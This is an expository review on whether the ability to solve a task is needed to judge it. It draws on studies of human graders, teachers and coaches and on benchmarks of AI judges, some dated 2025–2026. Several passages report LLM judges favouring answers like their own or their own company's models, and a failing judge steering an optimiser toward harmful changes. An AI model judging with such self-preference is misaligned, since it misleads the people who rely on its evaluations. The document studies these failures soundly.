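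*Redefining Revision for Freshmen* (Wallace and Hayes, 1991) reports the experiment with eight minutes of instruction mentioned earlier. First-year college students all revised the same text, and the uninstructed group was told only to make it better. The instructed group made more changes to the text as a whole, and judges rated their versions significantly better. Eight minutes is too short to become a much better writer, so these students could probably make such changes already but had not realised that revising included them.

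In the first of two experiments in *Better Revision in Eight Minutes?*, prompting students to revise the whole text improved their drafts of college application letters. In the second, the same prompt did not help students with low scores on the verbal part of the SAT, an American college admission test. Failing to find an effect is weaker evidence than finding one, but the obvious explanation is that a reminder of the standard helps only people with enough skill to apply it.

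All of these experiments except the one with essays and cards measured revisions, which require people to fix a text's faults as well as find them. A student with a low verbal score might have seen that a letter was badly organised but been unable to reorganise it, and that student would still have been of some use as a critic.

### Low and high scorers grading the same tests

Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, tested people's ability to judge performance separately from their ability to perform. They argued that in many fields, people need the same skills to do something well as to recognise that someone has done it well. This is close to the strict view, applied to people.

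In their third study, 84 Cornell University students took a 20-question grammar test. Each question showed a sentence with one part underlined, and the student had to decide whether that part was correct or which of four rewordings should replace it. Four to six weeks later, the researchers brought back the 17 lowest scorers and the 19 highest. They gave each of them five tests that other students had completed, chosen to reflect the whole group's range of scores, and asked how many questions each test-taker had answered correctly.

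| | Lowest scorers | Highest scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Number of graders | 17 | 19 |
| Own average score out of 20 | 9.2 | 16.4 |
| Average correlation of their grades with the true scores | 0.37 | 0.66 |
| Total error over five tests, in points | 17.4 | 9.2 |

The high scorers were better graders, but the groups were so small that the difference in correlation only just reached statistical significance. The low scorers still did better than guessing. If grades and scores both roughly follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.37 means that a grader puts two tests in the right order 62 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for 0.66.

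The low scorers look worse when judged by the size of their errors, which averaged about 3.5 points per test. Judging from the group averages, the true scores had a standard deviation somewhat under 3 points, so a grader who gave every test the class average would have been off by only about 2. The low scorers' grades must have been too high or too low overall, or too spread out. Grading every test too high or too low by the same amount would cancel out if the grades were used only to compare the tests, as it does with rewards in reinforcement learning.

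The model of a judge that grades by solving gives a benchmark for these results. The low scorers got 46 per cent of the questions right, well above the 20 per cent expected from blind guessing among five options. The model predicts an AUC of 0.66 for each answer at that accuracy, and 0.89 at the high scorers' 82 per cent. Over 20 questions, the total grades from such judges would correlate with the true scores at roughly 0.4 and 0.8 respectively. The low scorers did about as well as the model predicts. The high scorers did somewhat worse, perhaps because they were careless or because they made the same errors as the people they graded.

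But the low scorers must have either accepted some answers that differed from their own or shared many of the test-takers' mistakes. If they had marked every differing answer wrong, and their errors had been independent of the test-takers', they would have given an average score of about 7 out of 20 when the true average was about 13, for a total error of more than 30 points.

The study shows that grading these tests takes knowledge of the standard, but nobody had to write a sentence, so it leaves open whether graders must also be good at producing grammatical prose. Choosing the correct wording is itself a judgment, so the tests of "solving" and "judging" measured nearly the same thing.

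Kruger and Dunning also asked the graders to estimate their own standing again after seeing the five tests. The high scorers raised their estimated rank on the test from the 70th percentile to the 80th (their true average was the 89th). They had assumed that other students knew the answers too, and saw from the tests that many did not. The low scorers, who were at the 10th percentile, put themselves at the 61st before and the 65th after, a change that was not statistically significant. They had seen better answers than their own without recognising them as better. This suggests, though from only five tests, that weak judges learn little from looking at good work unless something marks it as good.

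### Ten minutes of training

Comparing low and high scorers can't show whether knowledge causes better judging, because the high scorers may also have been more careful or more motivated. Kruger and Dunning's fourth study addressed this by teaching some of the participants. They gave 140 students ten logic problems of a kind devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Each problem has four cards and a rule, and the student has to say which cards to turn over to test the rule. For example, the cards show A, 7, B and 4, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other.

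The answer is A and 4. An even number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 4. Nothing behind the 7 could break the rule, though it is a tempting choice.

The 37 lowest scorers solved an average of 0.3 problems out of ten but thought they had solved 5.5. The researchers then gave a random half of all the students a short packet on how to test the kind of rules used in the problems, while the rest spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Afterwards, all the students reviewed their own answers and marked each one right or wrong.

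Among the lowest scorers, those without training accurately marked 3.5 of their ten answers, which is worse than guessing, while those who read the training packet accurately marked 9.3. The untrained group consistently misunderstood the problem, which made their wrong answers look right to them. This is the extreme case of correlated errors, because the judge and the student are the same person.

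Nearly all of these students' answers were wrong, so a student who had lost confidence and marked everything wrong would have done just as well. The highest scorers' results help to rule out loss of confidence as the explanation. These students had solved every problem, and those who read the packet accurately marked an average of 9.9 of their ten answers, so the training rarely led them to mark a right answer wrong.

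The researchers assigned the training at random, so this is the strongest evidence in these studies that knowing the standard improves judging. The students did not need long experience of solving such problems or long exposure to other people's solutions. However, anyone who understands the rule for these problems can also solve them, so the training improved the students' solving as well as their judging. The students also judged only their own work, and might have been better or worse at judging someone else's.

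### Whether weak judges know that they are weak

Kruger and Dunning are best known for the broader claim that people with little skill greatly overestimate themselves because they lack the skill to see their own mistakes. Others named this the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the grammar study, the lowest scorers put their ability at the 67th percentile but scored at the 10th. The highest scorers put theirs at the 72nd but scored at the 89th.

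Critics reply that this pattern can arise even if low scorers have no less insight than everyone else. Suppose everyone guesses that they are at the 70th percentile. The bottom quarter is at the 12.5th percentile on average, so it overestimates itself by 57.5 points. The top quarter is at the 87.5th on average and underestimates itself by 17.5. The lowest scorers appear to have much less insight than the highest, even though nobody in this example has any.

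Regression to the mean and a general habit of rating oneself above average combine to produce this result. Regression to the mean is the tendency of people with extreme scores on one measure to have less extreme scores on another that is imperfectly related to it. The Psychologist's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* points out that the usual analysis invites this by using the same test score both to sort people by ability and to check their estimates. Kruger and Dunning had argued that regression alone would make the errors equally large at both ends, but the errors they found were nearly four times as large at the bottom. *Unskilled, unaware, or both?* (2002) answered that the habit of rating oneself above average explains the difference. When the analysis removed either factor, the errors were no longer lopsided. The paper also repeated the experiment and found no evidence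 that any of several candidate variables, including metacognitive skill, explained the link between low scores and inflated estimates.

Percentiles also make the errors look larger. Scientific American argues that comparing people's estimated rank with their actual rank grossly exaggerates how much the bottom quarter overestimate themselves. In the grammar study, the lowest scorers overestimated their rank on the test by 51 percentile points, but they overestimated their number of correct answers by only 3.7 out of 20.

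Defenders of the Dunning-Kruger effect objected in The Psychologist that critics had discussed a small part of more than twenty years of research and had ignored a published response to the 2002 criticism. *Still no Dunning-Kruger effect* (2023) again found little support for the hypothesis, using a method designed to avoid the statistical problem.

Kruger and Dunning's best evidence is their training experiment. Trained low scorers cut their estimate of how many problems they had solved from 5.3 to 1.0, while untrained ones raised theirs from 5.8 to 6.3. Regression to the mean would affect both groups alike, so it can't explain the difference. It is fair to conclude that teaching people a standard can show them their mistakes. It is much less certain whether unskilled people are generally worse than skilled people at assessing themselves.

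None of this undermines the grading study. The researchers sorted students by their own test scores and then measured how accurately each student graded other people, so they did not use the same score twice. If luck had put some students in the wrong group, the true difference in grading accuracy between good and poor grammarians would be larger than the one the researchers found.

Both sides also accept that low scorers tend to rate themselves too highly, but they disagree about why. Whatever the reason, a weak judge's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy, which matters when choosing a reviewer. Kruger and Dunning suggest, though they had no data on this point, that people need some knowledge of a subject before they can believe in their own wrong answers. Most people, for example, know that they can't translate Slovenian proverbs. If that is right, a reviewer with no knowledge may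 do little harm, because it will decline to comment, while one with a little knowledge will give confident bad advice.

### Knowing how without being able to

Kruger and Dunning argued that people must be able to perform a skill to judge it, but only in fields such as grammar and logic, where anyone who knows the rules can follow them. Other skills also depend on the body. A basketball coach may understand the game but be unable to dunk, and an appraiser of calligraphy may lack the steady hand needed to produce it. In such fields, they expected people to be able to recognise good work and to be painfully aware that they could not match it.

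McPherson and Thomas found in 1989 that tennis novices were worse than experts at telling whether particular attempts at a play had succeeded. Expert players have hit far more balls than novices, but they have also watched far more tennis and know more about tactics, and any of these differences could explain their better judgment. To isolate the effect of playing, researchers have to compare players with people who have watched just as much tennis but never played.

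The distinction also applies to mental tasks. Long multiplication follows a few simple rules, and most of the difficulty lies in applying them dozens of times without a slip. Someone who knows the rules but slips in most long calculations can still check any single line of another person's work. The more of a task's difficulty lies in carrying it out, the further a judge's ability to do the task can fall below its ability to judge it. The grammar test is at the opposite extreme, because a student who knew the answer had nothing left to carry out.

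Skilled performers can also be unreliable judges. In Kruger and Dunning's first study, 65 students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of eight professional comedians. They excluded one comedian, whose ratings had an average correlation of only 0.09 with those of the other seven. The average of the remaining seven had a reliability of 0.76. By the formula for averaging several raters, a single comedian's ratings had a reliability of about 0.31, slightly below the 0.34 for undergraduates who marked one another's papers with a rubric. Jokes and essays are too different for a close comparison, and some of the disagreement is a matter of taste. Still, professional experience had not given the comedians a common standard like the undergraduates' rubric.

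## Field evidence on teachers, tutors and coaches

Marking is only part of what a teacher or coach does. Professional comedians, for example, may disagree about jokes and still be good at training other comedians. Researchers have therefore also studied whether learners improve more under people who are good at the skill themselves. A simple comparison can mislead, because teachers who know their subject well may also be more motivated or work in better schools.

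### Teachers' knowledge of their subject

Metzler and Woessmann (2010), in *The Impact of Teacher Subject Knowledge on Student Achievement*, found a way round this problem in Peru, where a national survey had tested sixth-grade pupils and their teachers in both maths and reading. They studied 4,302 pupils who had the same teacher for both subjects, in schools with only one sixth-grade class. A dedicated teacher or a bright pupil should do well in both subjects, so these general advantages drop out of the difference between the two:

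$$y_M - y_R = \beta\,(T_M - T_R) + \text{other differences between the subjects}$$

Here $y$ is a pupil's score and $T$ is the teacher's, both in standard deviations, and $\beta$ is the effect on $y$ of one standard deviation of teacher subject knowledge. If that knowledge matters, pupils whose teacher is stronger in maths than in reading should also tend to be stronger in maths than in reading.

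They did, with a raw estimate for $\beta$ of 0.047. But the teachers' test scores were noisy, and the difference between two scores was noisier than either. Metzler and Woessmann calculated that only 46 per cent of the variation in $T_M - T_R$ reflected real differences in knowledge. Correcting for this raises the effect to about 0.10, enough to move an average pupil to the 54th percentile, probably after a single year with the teacher. The estimate hardly changed when they controlled for the hours spent on each subject, the teaching materials or the pupils' motivation.

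Peruvian pupils scored far below the average for richer countries, and Metzler and Woessmann leave open whether the result would hold elsewhere. The teachers' and pupils' tests also shared no questions, so it is impossible to tell which teachers, if any, knew less than their pupils. Those teachers would be the closest match to a weak feedback model.

### Knowing how to teach it

*Teachers' Mathematical Knowledge, Cognitive Activation in the Classroom, and Student Progress* (Baumert, Kunter and colleagues, 2010) separated knowing maths from knowing how to teach it. The study tested 181 German maths teachers and followed 4,353 of their pupils through tenth grade. One test covered subject knowledge, meaning a deep understanding of school maths, with questions such as whether 0.999… equals 1, and why.

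The other test covered pedagogical content knowledge, which is knowing how to make the subject learnable. In one question, teachers had to give as many ways as possible to explain to a pupil why −1 times −1 is 1. In another, they had to sketch a parallelogram for which pupils might fail to apply the area formula, such as one whose height falls outside the shape. This second task is close to diagnosis because teachers must know where and why pupils make mistakes.

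Both kinds of knowledge predicted how much classes learned, after the researchers controlled for the type of school and for pupils' earlier attainment, mental ability and background. The standardised coefficient was 0.42 for pedagogical content knowledge and 0.30 for subject knowledge. Two similar classes whose teachers were two standard deviations apart in pedagogical content knowledge would finish the year 0.33 standard deviations apart, a large difference given that the average pupil gained 0.35 over the year. If the teachers were instead two standard deviations apart in subject knowledge, the classes would finish about 0.23 apart.

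Without the control for type of school, the figure for pedagogical content knowledge is 0.46, and Baumert and colleagues think the true effect lies between the two estimates. The relationship was linear, with no sign of a threshold.

It is hard to say how much each kind of knowledge contributes on its own, because the two correlated at 0.79, the researchers fitted a separate model for each, and teachers were not randomly assigned to classes. Still, learning more maths seems to have helped with both. Teachers trained for academic schools had taken about a third more maths courses than those trained for other schools, but no more courses in teaching methods. They scored 1.26 standard deviations higher on subject knowledge and 0.43 higher on pedagogical content knowledge.

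Baumert and colleagues conclude that subject knowledge is a precondition for good teaching but cannot replace knowledge of how to teach. Teachers trained in the former East Germany knew about as much maths as those trained for non-academic schools in the other programme, but scored 0.60 standard deviations lower on knowledge of how to teach it. They also cite a case study of a teacher who understood the division of fractions reasonably well but could not give her pupils a correct representation of it.

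Little of the benefit seems to have come through feedback. Teachers with more pedagogical content knowledge set more demanding tasks that fitted the curriculum better. Their pupils also rated them as more supportive, on a scale that included clear explanations, patience and constructive responses to mistakes, but support had no significant effect on attainment once the researchers controlled for tasks and classroom management. Multiplying the estimates along each route suggests that the choice of tasks explained about five times as much of the link between teachers' knowledge and pupils' attainment as support did.

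A knowledgeable teacher helps in many ways that a judge or critic usually does not, such as choosing the tasks, explaining the subject from the beginning and keeping a class in order. Nearly all teachers also know more than their pupils, so these studies mostly compare teachers who are somewhat ahead of their pupils with those who are further ahead.

There is little evidence on whether a teacher's knowledge matters more or less as pupils improve. Baumert and colleagues cite a 1994 study by Monk in which teachers' subject training mattered more for pupils who already knew more, a finding that nobody had replicated. In their own data, pedagogical content knowledge had a larger coefficient in non-academic schools, where pupils were weaker, than in academic ones (0.54 against 0.29), but the difference was not statistically significant.

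### The expert blind spot

Expertise may also make it harder to see a subject as a beginner does. Nathan and Petrosino (2003), in *Expert blind spot among preservice teachers*, asked 48 trainee teachers to rank algebra problems by how hard pupils would find them. Some were equations and others were story problems. Suppose a plumber charges $40 for a visit plus $25 an hour, and the bill is $115. A pupil can subtract 40 from 115 and divide by 25 to get three hours, without writing the equation $25h + 40 = 115$.

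Pupils tended to find equations harder than story problems, but trainee teachers with more advanced maths education were more likely to think that pupils had to master equations before they could solve story problems. *An investigation of teachers' beliefs of students' algebra development* found a similar pattern among practising teachers. High school teachers predicted pupils' performance least accurately, and middle school teachers most accurately.

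Expertise may not be the cause, though. Nathan and Koedinger (2000), in *Teachers' and Researchers' Beliefs About the Development of Algebraic Reasoning*, found that the mistaken predictions closely matched the order implicit in textbooks, so high school teachers may have absorbed that order from the books they use. Lo (2006), in *Exploring the relationship between mathematics content knowledge and pedagogical content knowledge*, repeated the ranking exercise with 40 trainees and again found the mistake more often among those who knew more algebra. But one of the trainees Lo then interviewed had a high algebra score and did not make the mistake, so knowing a lot of maths does not make it inevitable.

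The blind-spot studies measured what teachers believed about pupils, not whether pupils learned less from teachers with the blind spot. In Peru and Germany, pupils learned more from teachers who knew more, so any harm from the blind spot there did not outweigh the benefit of the teachers' knowledge. In the German study, teachers in academic schools had far more subject knowledge than teachers in other schools and scored about 0.7 standard deviations higher on the questions about pupils' thinking and mistakes. They had been teaching for about two decades on average, so perhaps experience corrects a blind spot that is common among trainees.

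The results are also consistent with each other if knowing the material being taught helps but studying far beyond it adds little. The German test covered school maths, while Nathan and Petrosino looked at how far trainees had gone in advanced maths. Monk's study suggests the same pattern, since each extra university maths course a teacher had taken helped less than the one before, although this finding also lacked replication.

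A blind spot of this kind would matter more for a feedback model that writes critiques than for one that judges answers. An expert who misjudges what a beginner finds difficult can still see that an answer is wrong, but may write a comment that the beginner cannot use. This is one explanation for why the weaker writers made better use of comments from weaker peers.

### Tutors who do not know the subject

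In problem-based learning, which is common in medical schools, a small group of students works on an open-ended problem and decides what it needs to find out. The tutor asks questions and guides the discussion, but should leave the students to find the answers. This role is closer to a critic's than ordinary teaching. Some tutors are experts in the subject, and others are students themselves. McMaster University, an early adopter, favoured tutors without subject expertise to keep its academics from going back to lecturing.

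Leary, Walker and colleagues (2013), in *Exploring the Relationships Between Tutor Background, Tutor Training, and Student Learning*, combined 223 results from 94 studies that compared problem-based learning with traditional teaching. Students in the problem-based courses did better by 0.24 standard deviations. Tutors' subject expertise was unrelated to how much students learned, and students learned less when their tutors had more experience running problem-based groups.

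This is weaker evidence against a benefit from tutors' expertise than it looks. Each study compared a problem-based course with lectures, so Leary and colleagues had to compare expert and non-expert tutors across different courses, which may also have differed in their subjects, students and exams. The results varied far more from study to study than chance would explain, and that variation could easily hide a real effect of expertise.

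Other work on tutors does not settle the question. *Expert Versus Novice Tutors*, another meta-analysis, found that a mixture of peers and instructors did better than either alone. *Tutoring in problem-based learning medical curricula* (2005) calls the evidence on what makes a better tutor "generally inconclusive". One obstacle is that researchers define "expert" differently. In *The impact of tutor expertise on the students' scores in active learning*, Mlika, Majdi Zorgati and Mezni (2022) found that results varied widely and called for an agreed definition.

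There are two plausible reasons why non-expert tutors might do about as well as experts. *Observational analysis of near-peer and faculty tutoring in problem-based learning groups* describes the common view that tutors only slightly ahead of their students make up for knowing less by running groups and understanding learners better. Problem-based learning also requires less knowledge from the tutor, because students can look up what the tutor does not know. A tutor can usefully ask "What would rule out that diagnosis?" without knowing the answer, much as a critic can tell a student model to check the boundary cases.

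### Coaches whose players are better than they are

Coaching elite athletes is the nearest human case of supervising someone better than oneself. In *Why Do Leaders Matter?*, Goodall, Kahn and Oswald (2011) studied 68 head coaches in the National Basketball Association (NBA) over seven seasons from 1996 to 2003, and divided them into 26 who had never played in the NBA, 26 who had played but never made an all-star team, and 16 former all-stars.

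The table gives the share of games won. The last two columns cover only teams that appointed a new coach, and follow those teams even if the coach soon left.

| Coach's playing career | All seasons studied | Three seasons before new coach | First four seasons from appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never played in the NBA | 44.5% | 43.2% | 41.0% |
| Played, never an all-star | 48.8% | 42.8% | 46.3% |
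| Former all-star | 53.3% | 46.9% | 49.9% |

Coaches who were former all-stars won the most games, but they also joined better teams. Compared with their own past results, teams that hired former all-stars improved by 3.0 percentage points, teams that hired other former players improved by 3.5, and teams that hired non-players got worse by 2.2. On these figures, having played in the league is associated with better results, but having been a star is not associated with any further improvement.

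Using regressions, Goodall and colleagues estimated that a former all-star raised the share of games won by 5.9 to 11.4 percentage points compared with other coaches. The estimate depended on which other factors they controlled for, such as the team's payroll (a proxy for the quality of its players). They also found an advantage in the coach's first season, after controlling for the team's record the season before.

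However, teams choose their coaches, and an ambitious owner might hire a famous coach and also improve the team in other ways. The researchers tried to correct for this by predicting each coach's playing record from facts that should not directly affect results, including height and whether the coach was born or went to college in the team's state. This raised the estimated effect of a former all-star to between 17 and 23 points. But they entered height as zero for anyone who had never played in the NBA, so the height variable largely records whether the coach had been a player and is a poor way to remove the effects of selection.

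Goodall and colleagues also did not model who becomes a coach, which could bias the comparison in either direction. If teams value fame, a candidate who never played may need to be a better coach to get the job. The non-players in the sample would then be unusually talented, and the study would understate the value of playing experience. But retired stars who don't need the money may take up coaching only if they are especially suited to it, in which case the sixteen in the sample would coach better than the average former star, and the study would overstate that value.

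A trait such as tenacity might also make someone both a great player and a good coach. Goodall and colleagues reply that the coaches who had not been stars were extraordinarily driven too, and that coaches with more all-star selections did better. The second point is weak because a more tenacious player would probably have earned more selections.

If playing well does make people better coaches, better feedback may not be the reason. Goodall and colleagues suggest that great players may see the game in ways others cannot, but may also command more respect from highly paid athletes and attract better players to the team. Respect matters much less for an AI judge, because a training algorithm applies a reward regardless of the judge's reputation.

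The former all-stars were 51 years old on average, so they were no longer as good as the players they coached. Any benefit from their playing careers must have come from something they kept after their physical ability declined, such as knowledge of the game or reputation. A coach who had never played in the NBA won the championship during the period studied, so an NBA playing career was not necessary for success. But the data cannot show how much any coach improved the players, because every game has one winner and one loser, and the average team therefore wins half its games however good the league's coaching is.

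## Measurements of whether models that solve better also judge better

Researchers can measure solving and judging separately in an AI model by asking it to answer a set of questions and then to judge other answers to the same questions. This allows a cleaner comparison than a basketball team's record, which mixes the coach's contribution with the players'. Models that solve more questions tend to judge better, but the link is loose. It varies from task to task, and some kinds of training improve a model's solving while making its judging worse.

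### The first comparisons

Saunders and colleagues measured a model's judging and critiquing by how much each could improve the model's own answers. The model answered a question twice. To test its judging, the researchers kept the answer the model rated less likely to contain a flaw. To test its critiquing, they had the model criticise both answers and kept the one with the less serious valid criticism. People decided which criticisms were valid, or a program did if the task had a known answer.

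Both methods beat taking a single answer, except on tasks the model could not do at all. Even a perfect judge would have done no better on those tasks, because it would have been choosing between two wrong answers, so the exception does not support the strict view.

Judging worked better than critiquing for summaries and logic puzzles, while critiquing worked better for adding six-digit numbers and for multiple-choice reading questions. The comparison was slightly biased towards critiquing, because a model lost little by guessing wrongly at a fault. The person or program would discard the invalid criticism, but nothing checked the model's judgments in the same way.

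Luo, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models*, tested how well models judge whether answers to maths, coding and general-knowledge questions are right. They estimated a model's certainty on a question by sampling dozens of its answers and comparing how often the two most common ones appeared. Models judged less accurately on questions where their certainty was low, and had particular difficulty judging their own answers. Only the large models did clearly better than guessing.

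### JudgeBench

*JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) is a harder test, with 350 pairs of answers, each containing one right answer and one wrong one. GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, wrote both answers in each pair, so style offered few clues to which was right. The judge saw every pair in both orders and got no credit if its two verdicts conflicted, so random guessing would score only 25 per cent.

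Four models also tried to solve the questions themselves. The table gives the percentage each got right.

| Model | All questions: solving | All questions: judging | Maths: solving | Maths: judging | Coding: solving | Coding: judging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65 | 64 | 61 | 66 | 88 | 64 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 58 | 57 | 68 | 70 | 67 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 55 | 57 | 59 | 75 | 74 | 60 |
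| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40 | 47 | 38 | 64 | 64 | 26 |

(The published table evidently swaps Llama's solving scores for maths and reasoning, since only the other way round do they correspond to whole numbers of questions.)

Across all the questions, the four models rank in the same order as solvers and as judges, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. But they told the judge to write its own answer before comparing the two it was given, which pushes any model towards judging by solving the question itself. The closeness of the solving and judging percentages also means little, because picking one of two answers is a different task from finding the answer among as many as ten options.

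In coding, where the set had only 42 pairs, every model wrote a correct program more often than it recognised one. In maths, every model judged better than it solved, and Gemini judged almost as well as Claude despite solving far fewer problems. Tan and colleagues suggest that logical errors in maths are easier to spot. A fault in a program may show up only with particular inputs, and a judge that cannot run the program has to think of those inputs itself.

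Tan and colleagues also built 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers. Claude's judging score fell from 64 per cent on GPT-4o's pairs to 45 per cent on its own. GPT-4o's score fell less, from 57 per cent on its own pairs to 54 per cent on Claude's. Every pair came from a question that the model that answered it sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, so the new pairs tested Claude on questions it answered inconsistently. The strict view predicts Claude's drop, although Claude may also have been unusually likely to mistake its own wrong answers for right ones.

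Training a model specifically to judge helped a good deal. A judge that the company Skywork built from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 scored 53 per cent, compared with 41 for the original model. Skywork's reward model of the same size scored 62, which is higher than the 405-billion-parameter Llama. That comparison slightly favours the reward model, because it scores each answer separately and so its verdict cannot change with the order of the answers. On the coding pairs, the five reward models scored between 50 and 55 per cent, and a reward model would score 50 by guessing.

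Longer reasoning also raised the score of OpenAI's o3-mini, from early 2025, from 71 per cent at its lowest reasoning setting to 81 per cent at its highest, where it judged all 42 coding pairs correctly. The weakness in coding was therefore due to the 2024 models, or to how long they reasoned, rather than to the task of judging programs.

### Judges in 2026

Models have improved so much since o3-mini that judging pairs of responses written by GPT-4o is probably no longer a serious test for the best ones. Recent judges still struggle on tasks that have no answer key.

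In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) had models with downloadable weights judge records of AI agents serving customers or analysing data. The judging models flagged each step they thought contained an error and explained what was wrong. Experienced data scientists who checked the flags agreed with the strongest judge on the error's location in about 88 per cent of cases, but accepted both the location and the explanation in only 65 per cent. About a quarter of its correctly placed flags therefore came with a wrong or inadequate explanation. More capable judges did better, as did judges that reasoned for longer. The data scientists checked only flagged steps, so these figures do not count errors the judges missed.

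Goel and colleagues (2025) found that judges also overrate models that make the same mistakes they do. The marks a judge gave other models correlated at 0.84 on average with how closely their answers resembled its own. Some of this correlation is legitimate, because a good judge's answers resemble those of other good models, which deserve high marks. With accuracy held constant, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

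The same data support the link between solving and judging. A regression predicted the marks a judge gave a model from the model's true accuracy and its similarity to the judge. The weight on accuracy was about 0.5 when the judge was a small Qwen or Llama model, and about 1.0 when it was a much larger one from the same family. The stronger judges' marks followed accuracy more closely, but these judges still favoured models like themselves.

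An AI judge's preference for models from its own company can change which model looks best. *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (July 2026) tested whether models hold back from a confident answer when a medical question leaves out something they need to know. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 ranked second for safety when it was the judge, and near the bottom when other companies' models were. After an adjustment for each judge's overall strictness, judges still favoured models from their own company, but by less, and the effect for GPT-5.5 alone was not statistically significant. The AI judges were also more lenient than clinicians.

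### Competence and AUC on the same tasks

Chen and colleagues tested their prediction that a judge's competence limits its AUC. Their student was an agent built on Haiku, a small Anthropic model, that followed written instructions. An optimiser repeatedly proposed changes to the instructions and kept those that raised the agent's score against an answer key. A judge without the key, usually Anthropic's larger model Sonnet, scored the same answers, but the optimiser did not use its scores. The researchers measured Sonnet's competence by having it answer the questions on its own, counting unfinished answers as wrong.

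Sonnet solved 27 per cent of research mathematics questions with five options, where guessing would solve 20 per cent. Its AUC for telling right answers from wrong ones was 0.49, about the same as chance. On factual questions with free-text answers, it solved 57 per cent and had an AUC of 0.74.

Both AUC figures come from comparing answers to the same question. Pooling all the factual questions would have raised the second figure to 0.86, because a judge can score well on pooled questions just by telling easy questions from hard ones.

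Haiku also served as a judge. It solved 63 per cent of the factual questions, more than Sonnet did, but its AUC was only 0.63. Haiku had written the answers it was judging, so it probably repeated many of its own mistakes.

The only result that exceeded the predicted limit also came from Haiku. It solved 54 per cent of the hard science questions in GPQA Diamond, which should have capped its AUC at 0.69, but its AUC was 0.79. The agent had answered each question only once, so Chen and colleagues had to pool the questions, which may have inflated the figure. Haiku may also have understood a question better after seeing a worked answer. To reach 0.79 under the formula, it would have needed a competence of 69 per cent while judging, 15 points higher than when it worked alone. There is not enough data to distinguish between these explanations.

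Chen and colleagues repeated the measurements with four judges from other companies. The AUC figures in this table are all pooled.

| Judge | Solved: maths | Solved: factual | Solved: GPQA | AUC: maths | AUC: factual | AUC: GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 8% | 80% | 73% | 0.31 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| MiMo-7B | 11% | 42% | 42% | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek-8B | 14% | 35% | 37% | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.48 |
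| Qwen-7B | 21% | 33% | 26% | 0.32 | 0.77 | 0.55 |

Judges did badly in maths, where they could solve little, and much better on factual questions. V4-flash, the strongest of the four, judged well on the two tasks it could do and badly on the one it could not. (It ran out of room before answering three quarters of the maths questions, so its 8 per cent is a lower bound.)

Within a single task, though, competence predicted little about how well a model judged. Among the three small models, the AUC fell as competence rose on both factual questions and GPQA. MiMo solved 42 per cent of GPQA, well above the 25 per cent expected from guessing, but judged no better than chance. Chen and colleagues allow for this, since they present competence above guessing as necessary but not sufficient for useful judging. Four of the twelve AUCs exceed the formula's limit. Two of those four are on factual questions,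 where pooling had inflated the figures for Anthropic's models by 0.12 to 0.19.

A lack of skill alone doesn't explain the maths results. The judge with an AUC of 0.31 scored the wrong answer higher more than two thirds of the time, which is worse than guessing. These judges may have favoured the student's wrong answers because they would have given the same ones.

A developer applying the test needs an accurate measure of competence. Sonnet's accuracy on GPQA was 84 per cent when the researchers excluded unfinished answers and 63 per cent when they counted them as wrong. It was 55 per cent on a similar but newer set of questions, which Sonnet was less likely to have seen in training.

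### Letting the judge decide

Chen and colleagues then let judges decide which changes to the agent's instructions to keep. They counted a judge as passing if its AUC was reliably above 0.5. For comparison, they ran the process with decisions based on the answer key and with random decisions.

| Task | Who decided | AUC | Harmful changes accepted | Improvements rejected | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
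| Factual | Answer key | – | 0% | 0% | 0.908 |
| Factual | Passing judge | 0.74 | 0% | 44% | 0.825 |
| Factual | Failing judge | 0.62 | 33% | 33% | 0.842 |
| Factual | Random | – | 33% | 50% | 0.875 |
| Maths | Answer key | – | 0% | 0% | 0.363 |
| Maths | Failing judge | 0.43 | 50% | 50% | 0.238 |
| Maths | Random | – | 25% | 25% | 0.350 |

In maths, the agent did worse with the failing judge than with random decisions. The judge's AUC was below 0.5, so it tended to favour harmful changes.

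The passing judge never accepted a harmful change, but it rejected so many good ones that the agent scored no better than with random decisions, and slightly worse than with the failing judge. Small differences in the final scores mean little, because each method had only three runs on factual questions and two in maths. In maths, even decisions based on the answer key barely beat random ones, so perfect judging could have added little. The experiment supports using a competence test to screen out judges that might do damage, but it gives no reason to expect good results from a judge that passes.

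### Judging by a stated norm

All of these questions have an answer that the judge cannot see. Judging whether a request is safe under a written policy seems different, because the judge is given the standard and only needs to understand the request and apply the policy.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 models as judges of safety, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On requests in French, Arabic, Japanese and Korean, the judges averaged 67 per cent, on a measure where guessing gives 50. The researchers conclude that a model's general capabilities do not indicate how well it judges safety. One small model, Tiny Aya, had the best score for general knowledge in Korean but was the worst judge of Korean requests. Skill at following instructions did not predict how well models judged either, and some models that behaved safely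 were poor judges of safety.

The data don't fully support that conclusion. Among the ten general-purpose models, the average correlation between knowledge and skill at judging safety was 0.62 on one set of requests and 0.68 on another. Ten models are too few for a precise estimate, and a true correlation near zero or near 0.9 could produce a figure of 0.62. The study shows that knowledge is an unreliable guide to choosing a safety judge, but it doesn't show that knowledge is no guide at all.

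The policy also had surprisingly little effect on the judges' verdicts. Removing it hardly changed their accuracy. When Alloula and colleagues altered it, for example by declaring all mentions of self-harm safe and all mentions of sex unsafe, the judges changed about 5 per cent of their verdicts when they should have changed more than 15 per cent. Unusual rules were not a general difficulty, since most of the judges classified texts about sport almost perfectly when told that only ball sports were unsafe.

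Calling the categories "1" and "2" instead of "safe" and "unsafe" more than doubled the number of verdicts that changed when the policy changed. Some of the extra changes were wrong. When the judges applied a stricter policy to other models' replies in the four languages, the new names lowered their average accuracy from 68 to 49 per cent.

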